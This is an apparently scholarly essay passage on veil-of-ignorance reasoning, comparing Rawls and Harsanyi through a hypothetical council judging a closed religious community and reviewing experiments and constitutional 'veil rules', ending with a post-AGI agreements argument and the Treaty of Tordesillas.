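| Constitution | Each member of A | Each member of B | Average | Worst position |
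|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 | 5 |

Harsanyi picks X and Rawls picks Y. Harsanyi would switch to Y if A's share of the population fell below three sevenths (about 43%). Rawls would pick Y even if B had only one member.

Harsanyi called maximin "a highly irrational decision rule", and Rawls agreed that it usually is. A maximin chooser prefers a gamble that pays 0.01 or 1 to one that pays 0 or 100. Rawls defended the rule only for special cases. At first he stressed that the parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave this a minor role. The crucial conditions were that the worst position under the safe option is acceptable and the worst position under the others is not. So the argument for Y works only if 5 is an acceptable life and 2 is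 not. If people at 2 are already comfortable, Harsanyi's rule looks more sensible.

2 could well be unacceptable when the survival of a religion is at stake. Rawls thought that people who would risk the right to practise their faith for a chance of extra benefits don't take their convictions seriously. This helps B a good deal, because any party might turn out to be one of B's believers. The parties would therefore reject a constitution that let a majority ban B's worship, however much the majority enjoyed the ban.

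Harsanyi's rule offers B no such guarantee. Roemer (2001), in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, extended Harsanyi's argument and found that it implied moving resources from disabled people to able ones. C could argue similarly for taking B's stars if C's digital minds got more happiness from each star.

### Where do the figures come from?

The table assumes that one scale can measure the lives of people with rival values. Harsanyi's rule depends heavily on this. He also argued for it without a veil, from a few axioms. If people's preferences and a judge's moral preferences are all consistent in the way decision theory requires, and the judge always prefers an option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, then her ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

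W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight greater than zero.

Treating everyone equally means giving their utilities equal weight, but the utilities that decision theorists derive from a person's choices have no natural unit, so equal weights mean little until someone chooses one. If we multiply all of B's figures by 13, they still describe the same choices by B's members. But the averages become 11.6 for X and 11.9 for Y, so Harsanyi's rule now picks Y.

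Harsanyi answered that we compare people by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes and upbringing. Someone who hates fish can allow for how much a fish lover enjoys it. Allowing for another person's values is harder. Suppose one of B's founders believes that her grandchildren will lose their souls outside the settlement. A delegate from A can feel how frightened she is, but has to decide whether to count the fear or the loss of a soul.

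Using primary goods avoids some of this guesswork, since the council could look up a person's income and legal rights. But if B's founders think wealth corrupts people, an index of wealth will not measure how well they live either.

Digital minds create another difficulty. Suppose X also lets C run 900 digital minds, each living at level 5. The average under X falls to (920 + 4,500) ÷ 1,000 = 5.42, which is below Y's 5.9, so Harsanyi's rule now favours Y, even though nobody in A or B is worse off. The total under X rises from 920 to 5,420, so a follower of Sidgwick, who wanted the greatest total good, would like X even more. Harsanyi noted that the average and the total can disagree when population size varies, and he thought the average gave much better results.

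Under either rule, C could influence the verdict by deciding how many minds to run. The number of minds doesn't itself matter under maximin, but a single mind under Y with a life worse than 2 could reverse the verdict.

### The charge of bias

In a 1973 review of Rawls's book, Nagel objected that primary goods are much more useful to people who want to pursue their own individual plans than to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. Michael Teitelman had made a related criticism in "The Limits of Individualism" (1972). Adina Schwartz's *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) gave the example of a socialist who believes that people fulfil themselves through their work, and that wanting more than a modest amount of wealth would harm him.

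B's founders could add that primary goods such as liberty and wealth serve some aims better than others. A member of A who wants to travel and choose her own trade benefits from any extra liberty and money, and it hardly matters to her what her neighbours do with theirs. B's founders want to live among people who all keep one rule for life. Their own liberty does little to achieve this, and the community fails if enough other members use theirs to leave. Wealth may make that more likely by paying for the journey. Parties who aim only to get more primary goods will therefore choose a society that suits the member of A.

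Kis (2002) argues in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls faces a dilemma if primary goods are not neutral. Behind the veil, the parties couldn't know that getting more of these goods is in their interest, so they couldn't choose rationally. Without the veil, they would start bargaining, and the strong would do better than the weak.

Kis's own example is milder than B. It compares two societies that both protect basic rights. One relies on private property, markets and associations that people join and leave as they like. In the other, people are born into communities and share overlapping claims to the same property. Rawls thinks self-respect comes partly from voluntary associations, and this view favours the first society. A communalist may think that self-respect should come from belonging and tradition. They could therefore still charge the original position with bias even if B let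 its members leave.

Michael Sandel argued in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that a party without attachments to faith or family is not a neutral version of a real person, because many people don't experience these attachments as something they chose and might exchange. Rawls's defenders reply that the veil only restricts which reasons count, much as a mathematician ignores her religion when checking a proof. The comparison is fair for facts such as race. But B's believers, unlike the mathematician, think their religion is highly relevant to the question they are deciding, which is how children should grow up.

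### Rawls's replies, tested on B

Rawls partly expected the objection. He admitted that some people may not want more primary goods "for religious or other reasons", but pointed out that nobody has to accept a larger share. This is a good answer about money, which a community of ascetics can give away, but a poor one about liberty, because B's founders can decline to use their own right to leave and still lose the settlement when others use theirs.

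In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), Rawls conceded that primary goods do not serve all conceptions of the good equally well and that some ways of life will do badly under his principles. He said the original position is meant to be fair to persons, not to their conceptions of the good. He added that if a way of life can't keep its followers when everyone is free and tolerant, we should ask whether its disappearance is a loss.

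Much depends, for B, on which persons the council has in mind. The founders would lose something important, but a child born in the settlement is also a person, and a party behind the veil might turn out to be that child. The reply is therefore strongest where B is most demanding, and much weaker against a settlement of adults who all chose to come.

Rawls's second essay on the subject, "Social Unity and Primary Goods", appeared in the same Sen and Williams volume as Harsanyi's. It compares a man content with milk, bread and beans to one miserable without expensive wines. Rawls thought the second man had no claim to extra income, because citizens can adjust their aims to the resources they expect to have. He also made clear that primary goods rest on an ideal of citizens who can cooperate on fair terms and form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, rather than on a survey of what people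 happen to want.

This concedes a great deal to B's founders, who regard revising one's faith as a temptation to resist. The philosopher Allen Buchanan tried to do without the ideal by arguing that anyone might be mistaken about the good, and so has a reason to want the freedom and money to change course. Kis replies with the case of an ascetic who gives away everything he doesn't need to survive. If he starts saving in case he becomes a hedonist, he is failing to live by his present beliefs. The reply seems right about the ascetic's own life, but it gives him no reason to stop his daughter from saving.

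In another defence, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people who want a communal life need others to join them, and if they can't persuade enough people, those who decline have done them no injustice. Kis objects that communities can collapse without anybody choosing this. For example, villagers might share their surplus in bad years. If one year each sells a little of it at market, expecting the others to go on sharing, the next family with a failed harvest has to borrow from a lender. The arrangement then ends, although every villager might have preferred to keep it.

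The same could happen to B if members left one by one, each assuming that the rest would stay. But adults who fear this could sign a contract to stay for, say, twenty years. Such a contract would solve the villagers' problem without binding anyone who had not signed, including B's children. Kis thinks the communalists are wrong, but not for the reason Kymlicka gives.

In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) narrowed his theory's ambitions. He no longer expected citizens to share a moral outlook, only a political conception of justice that people of different religions could each endorse for their own reasons. He still denied that his view was "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism", a charge he discussed in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*. He argued that a state could avoid aiming to promote any one way of life but could not affect all of them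 equally. Every society leaves out some ways of life that have real value, and their loss may be regrettable without being unjust.

Rawls also discussed religious groups that want to shield their children from modern culture. He thought the state should ask that the children learn their basic rights, including that leaving the faith is not a crime. Their schooling should also prepare them to support themselves and encourage them to cooperate with other citizens on fair terms. He admitted that this might make them more liberal than their parents wanted. On these terms, B could keep its schools but could not stop its members from leaving.

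A drawback of the new position is that it starts from the traditions of constitutional democracies, as Rawls said in his earlier essay *Justice As Fairness*. Pettit, in *A Theory of Justice?* (1974), had already argued that the choice Rawls attributes to everyone reflects an upbringing common in Western democracies. Kis complains that we can't use the later theory to judge whether constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. The council has to decide nearly the same question. If B has never accepted a democratic constitution, A's delegates can't justify the verdict by appealing to what such a constitution implies.

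Rawls's version of the original position does favour individualists to some extent, and he more or less said so. The bias comes from what the parties want and how they rank it, not from the veil itself. Suppose 95 of every 100 children in B's settlements grow up happy, while five are desperate to leave. Harsanyi's chooser is also behind a veil, but she might approve the settlements if the 95 were happy enough. Rawls's parties would reject the settlements because the parties give basic liberties priority.

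The council might therefore look for something more neutral to distribute. The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman imagined "manna", a resource that people could divide without limit and turn into anything they liked. Stars are fairly close to manna, and dividing them equally would not assume that B's members want wealth or free speech. But Kis points out that parties who want only manna have no reason to put liberty first. An equal division would be better for B's founders, but it would not help the five unhappy children.

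### Who is behind the veil?

Rawls mentions states and churches as alternatives to persons as the parties, and the council could similarly have each party represent a value system. A party who might turn out to speak for B would probably demand a guaranteed share for every value system. But the children who want to leave B would lose their representative, and A could gain shares by splitting into ten sects with slightly different creeds.

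Foreigners have no representative in Rawls's original position, because he treats the society as self-contained. He imagined a second original position for relations between societies, in which the parties represent whole peoples. They would tolerate some non-liberal societies. But in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he required those societies to let their members emigrate, so B would not qualify.

Rawls had more trouble with future people. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, but they know they are all contemporaries, so they could agree to save nothing for their successors. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and no agreement can change that. Rawls suggested treating the parties as heads of families who care about their descendants. He also suggested having them choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The second idea suits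 the council better, because the first would have B's founders speak for B's children, and the dispute is about whether they should.

Rawls refused to include everyone who could possibly exist, because he thought the original position would then stop being a natural guide to intuition. This exclusion disadvantages C the most, because parties who might be merely possible people would have a strong reason to choose whichever constitution created the most minds, as long as those minds had lives worth living.

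Rawls thinks people are entitled to equal justice because they can have a conception of the good and a sense of justice, two abilities he calls the moral powers. Most or all animals lack a sense of justice. The philosopher Mark Rowlands has replied that nobody deserves to be born human any more than they deserve to be born rich, so the veil should also hide a party's species. The parties would then have to consider what B's farms were like for the livestock.

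An artificial mind with both powers would seem to qualify, since neither power requires a body. But C could build minds that never question their goals, and these would arguably lack the power to revise a conception of the good. If the council used Rawls's test, C could decide how many of its minds counted by choosing how to build them.

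## How veil-of-ignorance reasoning changes people's choices

A's delegates can each reason from behind a veil of ignorance, but Rawls's argument doesn't show whether this would change their verdict on B. Researchers have tested the veil on real people since at least the 1970s. It usually changes what people choose, although different experiments have moved them towards different principles.

### Students choosing an income distribution

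*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes 98 experiments with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. In most of them, the students read about four principles for distributing income, passed a test on them and then tried to agree on one. They knew that a random draw would assign each of them one of the resulting incomes. If they couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

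A practice problem shows how the principles differ. It listed four societies, each with five income classes. If the classes are equally large, each principle picks a different society (incomes are in thousands of dollars a year):

| Principle | Incomes in the society it picks | Average | Lowest | Groups that chose the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average (Harsanyi) | 32, 27, 24, 13, 12 | 21.6 | 12 | 10 of 81 |
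| Highest average with a floor, here 14 | 31, 24, 21, 16, 14 | 21.2 | 14 | About three in four |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor, here 15 | 28, 22, 20, 17, 13 | 20.0 | 13 | Few |
| Highest floor (Rawls) | 21, 20, 19, 16, 15 | 18.2 | 15 | 1 of 81 |

In this example, a floor of $14,000 raises the poorest class's income by $2,000 and costs only $400 of average income. Rawls's principle raises the poorest class's income by another $1,000, but that costs $3,000 of average income. The students argued similarly. They didn't want anyone to starve, but they thought people needed a reason to work. One wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

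Groups in all three countries preferred an income floor, even though Poland was communist at the time. The floor averaged around $11,000 in North America and nearly $20,000 in Poland. Seven groups, all in Warsaw, failed to agree on anything. The experimenters there had cut the discussions short.

### Fairness or insurance?

A student who votes for a floor may care about the poor or may just be insuring herself. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated these motives in an experiment with 167 students in Mannheim. Each student decided how much of a 12-unit prize the person in a strong position would give to the person in a weak one. Half of any gift was lost, so an equal split left each person with 4 units.

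| What the student knew | Average gift, men | Average gift, women |
|---|---|---|
| She had the strong position | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| She had an even chance of either position, and someone else got the other | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| She had an even chance of either position, and nobody got the other | 2.7 | 3.7 |

If the veil worked only by making people cautious, the last two rows would be the same. They were almost the same for men, but women gave more when a second person was involved. In the journal version, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) concludes that many participants wanted equality for its own sake as well as for insurance. But only 13.7% went as far as Rawls and chose the equal split behind the veil, compared with 4.2% when nobody else was affected.

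This was a weak test of Rawls's rule, because he defended it only where the worst position is unacceptable, and losing a small prize is not a disaster. *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, by Teng, Wang and Yang, tested a choice with worse consequences for the loser. Participants again chose how to split money between two people, with options ranging from 240 units for one and nothing for the other to 80 units each. They then earned more by dragging sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint. In one version, only people who had received at least 75 units could see a number showing the slider's position, which made the task much easier. The equal split was the only option that guaranteed this help to both people, and a clear majority chose it.

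That supports Rawls's claim that people will protect the worst position when it is bad enough. But it is weak evidence of concern for others, because an entirely selfish person who wasn't worried about risk would also choose the equal split if seeing the numbers let her finish at least three more sliders.

### Footbridges, charities and ventilators

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied the veil to particular dilemmas instead of whole societies. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and preregistered four of the experiments.

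One experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a bridge into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing would give them a 5 in 6 chance of living, and not pushing a 1 in 6 chance. They then said whether pushing was morally acceptable. The veil group was more likely to approve of pushing than a control group that answered only the moral question.

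The veil had a similar effect in a medical dilemma, a question about self-driving cars and a choice between charities. Huang described the charity experiment to Marketplace (2020). Participants in the veil group imagined a one-in-three chance of being an American who would benefit from a $200 donation, and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian who would. They were more likely than the control group to give the money to the Indian charity.

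Answering the selfish question takes little more than arithmetic. The more interesting result is that people's answers carried over to a moral question with no veil, though this may be because people like to be consistent. The self-driving car experiments partly tested whether arithmetic explains the effect. A car could swerve and kill its passenger, or drive on and kill nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, while the control group worked through the same problem with a 9 in 10 chance. The veil group was still more willing to sacrifice the passenger, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

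This check is less convincing about consistency, because the reversed odds gave the control group a selfish reason to save the passenger, and they may have stuck to that answer. However, Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, the pull of an earlier answer on a later one, can't explain their results.

The most useful result for the council comes from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked Americans about a doctor with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whichever patient got the ventilator would live to 80. The veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient.

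In the first study, with 414 participants, the veil raised the share who thought the doctor could give the ventilator to the younger patient from 53% to 66%. The second study aimed for 1,276 participants and analysed 1,256. The overall rise was smaller, from 53% to 61%, but there were enough older people to compare age groups:

| Age of participant | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% of 292 | 62% of 199 |
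| 31–59 | 47% of 399 | 61% of 256 |
| 60 and over | 33% of 73 | 62% of 37 |

Without the veil, people's answers depended heavily on their age, but behind it the three age groups agreed almost exactly, as we would expect if the veil had removed a self-serving bias. However, the oldest group behind the veil had only 37 people, and about 45% of the veil participants failed a comprehension check, compared with 13% of the control group. When the researchers included everyone, even those who failed the check, older people's support still rose from 33% without the veil to 55% with it.

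### Rules for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five studies and analysed answers from 2,101 of them. Each participant had one of four fields, some with many more trees than others, and earned a bonus for harvesting trees. Participants also chose one of two rules for an AI assistant, which would either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields. The veil-of-ignorance group chose before learning which fields they had.

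The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who choose an option divided by the number who don't. If half the control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.2 would mean that about 69% of the veil group did, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean about 90%.

| Study | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) | Did the veil make choices more stable afterwards? |
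|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | Yes |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | Yes |
| 3. Playable game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | Yes |
| 4. Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No significant difference |
| 5. Neutral labels for the rules | 235 | No significant effect | No significant difference |

The last column comes from a test of whether people kept their choice once the veil was gone. After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose now. The most informative participants were those whose rule had helped them the first time but would not help them in the new field. Among these participants in study 2, 66% of those in the veil group who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that rule, compared with 30% in the control group. Only about three in ten of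 those who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible kept that rule in either group.

This is encouraging, since a council's members would need to stand by a fair rule after they found out who would lose. However, the second choice was hypothetical, so nobody gave up any money by sticking to their principles.

Weidinger and colleagues also argue that fairness mattered more than caution. In study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in the veil group's choices, while attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged will probably mention fairness whatever their real motive. The Mannheim experiment is better evidence on this point because it changed the situation instead of asking people to explain their choices.

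In study 5, participants still saw charts of who would get what, but the rules were labeled only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The study was small and could have missed a moderate effect, but the veil may work partly by making people more responsive to moral language, such as the word "disadvantaged". If so, whoever wrote the council's questions would have some influence over its verdict.

### The greater good or the worst-off?

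The veil moved participants towards the greater good in the dilemmas and towards the worst-off in the harvesting game. These results conflict less than they seem to, because only the harvesting game made participants choose between the greater good and the worst-off. On the footbridge, somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst position is equally bad either way and Rawls's rule favours neither option. In the ventilator case his rule even supports the utilitarian answer, at least if we compare whole lives, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65.

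Neither set of studies let participants choose a compromise principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer did, and most of their groups chose it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding such mixed principles to future experiments on AI.

The questions differed too, because participants in the dilemmas heard exact odds and said what they selfishly wanted, which is close to Harsanyi's version of the veil. In *The Prince and the Pauper*, Leong (2014) asked 195 people to imagine being one of two separated twins, one rich and one poor, and to divide the rich twin's million dollars. When they had a 20% chance of being the rich twin, 8% wanted to give most of the money to the poor one. When the chance was 50%, 40% did. Self-interest should produce the opposite pattern, so people may not reason very carefully about such odds.

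Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that what is right depends on outcomes. This seems too strong, because a different set of options led people to protect the worst-off. The options the council puts to a vote therefore matter. If council members can only admit B or exclude it, they may never discover that most of them would have admitted B on condition that B's members could leave.

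### The experiments hide positions, not values

All these experiments hid participants' positions, such as their income, field or age, but not their values, so they do not test impartiality between value systems. Hörisch acknowledges that participants in any laboratory know much more about themselves than Rawls's parties do. In the ventilator experiment, for example, a 70-year-old who imagined being 25 could keep her religion and her politics, and neither was at stake in the question.

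The studies are therefore fairly good evidence about material stakes. A veil might well make C's delegates less eager to take B's stars. But it could make A's delegates, whose stake is in values, more hostile to B than they were before. A delegate from A who imagines a one-in-ten chance of being born in B's settlements will probably picture someone with her own love of freedom who can't get out.

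In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) points out that people's political commitments and group attachments don't disappear when an experimenter asks them to be impartial. Language models have no class, sex or nationality, so Neuman proposes a research programme to test veil-of-ignorance reasoning on them. Researchers would tell a model that it is rich, that it is poor, or that its wealth is unknown, and compare its choices. They would also use invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, to stop the model from repeating familiar political arguments.

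Neuman accepts that a model might seem impartial only because it repeats the views that educated English speakers publish most or that its developers rewarded. If those views resembled A's, the model could pass every test for bias towards the rich and still be unfair to B.

### A test of impartiality between value systems

A better experiment would need people with strong, opposed convictions and a decision that affected those convictions but not their income. Suppose researchers recruit 600 devout conservatives and 600 committed secular liberals. Each participant reads about a community that has applied for a grant, then decides whether to bar the community from the fund permanently. The community requires adult members to stay for ten years. Half the participants read that it is a religious order, and half that it is a secular commune.

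Before deciding, each participant would do one of four things:

1. Nothing, as a control.
2. Read how members of the community describe their lives.
3. Read the same descriptions, then imagine an equal chance of being anyone the decision affects, while keeping her own beliefs.
4. Read the same descriptions, then imagine an equal chance of being any of those people, with that person's beliefs as well.

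The researchers would measure how much more often participants barred communities from the other side than communities from their own. If the control group barred 60% of opposing communities and 35% of those on their own side, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Suppose reading the descriptions reduced the gap to 22 points, and imagining a different position left it at 22, but imagining different beliefs reduced it to 10. That would be evidence that people can be more impartial between value systems, and that the usual veil is not enough to make them so.

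Two additions would make the result more trustworthy. Members of each community could check participants' summaries of that community's beliefs, since participants can't imagine holding a belief they have misunderstood. The researchers could also ask participants to decide again a month later, with real grants at stake both times, to see whether the effect lasted.

Even this experiment couldn't reproduce the stakes of permanent exclusion, and a smaller gap wouldn't show that participants had judged either community correctly. They might close the gap by barring friendly communities as often as opposing ones, which would make them more impartial but leave B no better off.

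## Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Participants in many of the veil experiments had to imagine that they didn't know their own position, but the council's delegates might really not know theirs. If they met before anyone had reached another star, neither A nor C could be sure of ending up in control, and each might accept limits on the winner in case it lost. People in this situation are behind a veil of uncertainty, which means they know who they are but not how a lasting rule will affect them.

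### Why lasting rules are easier to agree on

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this kind of uncertainty in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a self-interested person chooses the voting rule for a long series of later decisions. She can't predict which ones she will win, so she assumes she will win some and lose others, and picks a rule that would suit an average member of the group.

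She has to balance two risks. If only a few people have to agree, the group will often make decisions that hurt her. If nearly everyone has to agree, each member can hold out for better terms, and the bargaining may never end. She would accept a fairly low threshold for most public services, but want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property or rights. By this argument, a delegate who doesn't know which value system the council will try to exclude next should want almost everyone's consent for any exclusion.

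Buchanan's standard example, according to Econlib, was the law on who pays for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them could agree on a rule without pretending to know less than they do. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) adds that Buchanan, like Rawls, thought rules have authority because people chose them under fair conditions. On that view, a rule that A and C chose without B would have no authority over B.

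In 1985, Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan argued that the more general and lasting a rule is, the harder it is to predict who will benefit. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price for milk because he knows what it would cost him. He might still accept a permanent rule against political interference with any price, since he can't easily work out whether he would gain or lose overall.

An exclusion decision is as lasting as any rule, but it isn't general. If the council votes on whether to exclude B, everyone knows that B would bear the burden. The veil of uncertainty would protect B more if the council had to agree on a general procedure for exclusions before anyone had proposed a specific exclusion.

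### Rules that hide who will gain

Legislators can also work behind a partial veil after the constitution is in force. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) contrasts veil rules, which leave decision-makers unsure who will benefit, with conflict-of-interest rules, which make them certain that they won't benefit themselves. Suppose an official who regulates the stock market owns shares. A veil rule could make her put them in a blind trust, so she can't tell which decisions would raise their value. A conflict-of-interest rule could make her sell them.

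A conflict-of-interest rule for C's delegates could leave empty any star the council refused to B, so that C could not get it. A veil rule would assign such stars by random draw, so the delegates would know only that C might gain. Leaving the stars empty removes the conflict more thoroughly, but C is more likely to agree to the draw.

Vermeule discusses several ways to create this uncertainty:

| Method | Example in American law | A counterpart on the council | Main weakness |
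|---|---|---|---|
| Looking forward only | Legislatures can't punish acts that were legal at the time | A ban on closed settlements covers only those founded later | Members may already know who plans to found one |
| Generality | Legislatures can't pass a law convicting a named person | The ban covers every closed community, not just B | B may be the only one |
| Durability | Courts follow their own precedents | The test applied to B will later apply to A | People care more about the near future |
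| Delay | A pay rise for Congress has to wait until after the next House election | New shares take effect in fifty years | The decision may be out of date by then |
| Randomness | Courts draw jury pools by lot | A draw decides who gets the refused stars | People dislike leaving serious matters to chance |

A rule that applies only to future conduct can still single people out if it isn't general. Vermeule's example is a law that would execute "anyone named Vermeule" who steals in future, in a place with only one Vermeule and no other law against theft. A ban on closed communities would have more general wording, but if only B wants a closed community, A and C would know just as surely that the ban could never apply to them.

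Vermeule also doubts that durable rules make people much more impartial. At the American constitutional convention, George Mason told the wealthy delegates that their descendants would certainly end up scattered through the lowest classes, so even selfish men should protect the poor. Gouverneur Morris pointed out that nobody could say which state his children would live in. Many delegates pursued the short-term interests of their own states anyway, and the convention had to settle the major questions partly by bargaining. Knowing that a rule is permanent will do little to make a delegate impartial if he cares much more about the next twenty years than about the next thousand.

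Veil rules have drawbacks too. If every law took effect ten years after it passed, legislators would be more impartial, but the law would always reflect what people knew a decade earlier. Veil rules also reduce motivation, because people do less when they can't see what they would gain. Vermeule thinks this helps explain why the American constitution applies veil rules mainly to Congress and hardly at all to the president, since the framers worried that Congress would do too much and the president too little.

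### Hiding the parties' names

A simpler veil hides facts about the person being judged. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives several examples. Orchestras hired more women after they began holding auditions behind a screen. Many scientific journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury until after the verdict.

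The council could likewise read each value system's charter under a code name, but other facts can reveal the hidden one. Hertwig and colleagues describe an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care without data on their race. It used past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

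The problem would be worse for B. A violinist's sex is not part of the music, so a screen can hide it and still let the judges hear everything they need. But the council has to judge the rule against leaving, and that rule identifies B. Code names could still hide less relevant facts, such as B's old quarrels with A or how many stars C would gain from a refusal.

Hiding a relevant fact can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk assessment that ignores sex makes women look more dangerous than they are. If B closed its settlements because outsiders had persecuted it, a council that didn't know B's history might see the closure as cruelty rather than self-defence.

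### What an even chance of everything is worth

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements about the long-term future are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Its main example concerns the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period when AI progress speeds up enormously. Each power has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

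Forethought assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. A logarithm expresses this. With u(r) = log₁₀ r, having 10,000 units is worth 4 and having 1 unit is worth 0, so the expected utility of the gamble is

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units would be equally good, because the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much, with a utility of about 3.7.

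The same method works for other odds. If one side's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 4p to it. It prefers an equal split only if 4p is less than 3.7, so p must be below about 0.92. The same limit applies to the other side's chance, 1 − p, so p must also be above about 0.08. Outside that range, the stronger side would rather gamble than accept half.

They could still agree on an unequal split:

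| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Forethought concludes that both sides should make a deal as early as they can, even if one is already ahead. Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning, which leaves 8,409 units to bargain over. By next year, new information will have moved that chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The amount to bargain over would then be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685. The leader may want to hold out because waiting improves its position on average, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share for agreeing now and still be better off.

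The arithmetic is right, but the results depend heavily on the assumption that both sides value resources logarithmically. If both sides valued resources by their square root, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and an equal split would suit both only if each side's chance of winning were between about 30% and 70%. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and an equal split would never suit both.

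C may well be close to that last case. It wants as many digital minds as possible, so its thousandth star may matter almost as much as its first. If A's utility is logarithmic and each has an even chance of winning, C will refuse anything less than 5,000.5 units, while A will accept anything over 100. C could therefore demand almost 9,900 of the 10,000 units. An agreement made in ignorance can be very unequal if one party is much more afraid of losing than the other.

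### Keeping the agreement, and regretting it

The most obvious objection is that the winner would break its promise. A power that could take everything would no longer need to worry about sanctions or its reputation, and no higher authority could stop it. Forethought suggests several remedies. The two sides could grow in small, matched steps so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal and take everything. Each side could also build AI systems that would enforce the terms even if it later wanted to break them, or the two could jointly build a military force to enforce them. The parties would have to rely on these methods before they had been tested, and each side would have trouble checking what the other's systems were designed to do. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

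The parties could instead agree for only about twenty years and then renegotiate. This limits the damage from a bad deal, but whoever is stronger when the deal expires will demand better terms, so both sides may race to gain power before then.

Another objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Forethought worries that they would later realise their reasoning was poor even at the time. This is different from regretting insurance you never needed, since buying it may still have been the right decision. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

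Forethought proposes safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to pass a test of understanding, or be allowed to stake no more than, say, 10% of their future claims. A later review could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. The cap seems the most reliable safeguard. The power to cancel could undermine the whole agreement if the winner had any influence over the review, because the winner would want the deal to be judged a mistake.

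These safeguards protect the people who sign, but two powers that divide the future between them can easily hurt a third. Forethought's general case for early deals, that they improve everyone's prospects and make "nobody worse-off", may therefore not hold for those left out.

### A treaty about unknown lands

Spain and Portugal made such a division in 1494. Columbus had returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and the pope soon granted Castile the newly found lands more than 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands. Portugal protested. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*, negotiators then moved the line 270 leagues further west. They settled this on 7 June 1494, when Europeans had seen little of the Americas beyond a few Caribbean islands.

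The English text published as *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* draws a line from pole to pole and gives Portugal everything east of it "forever", including lands nobody had yet discovered, and Spain everything west of it. Each country promised not to send ships to explore, trade or conquer in the other's half, and to hand over any land its ships found there by accident. They asked the pope to confirm the treaty and to censure anyone who broke it. They never specified how to find the line at sea, according to Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*.

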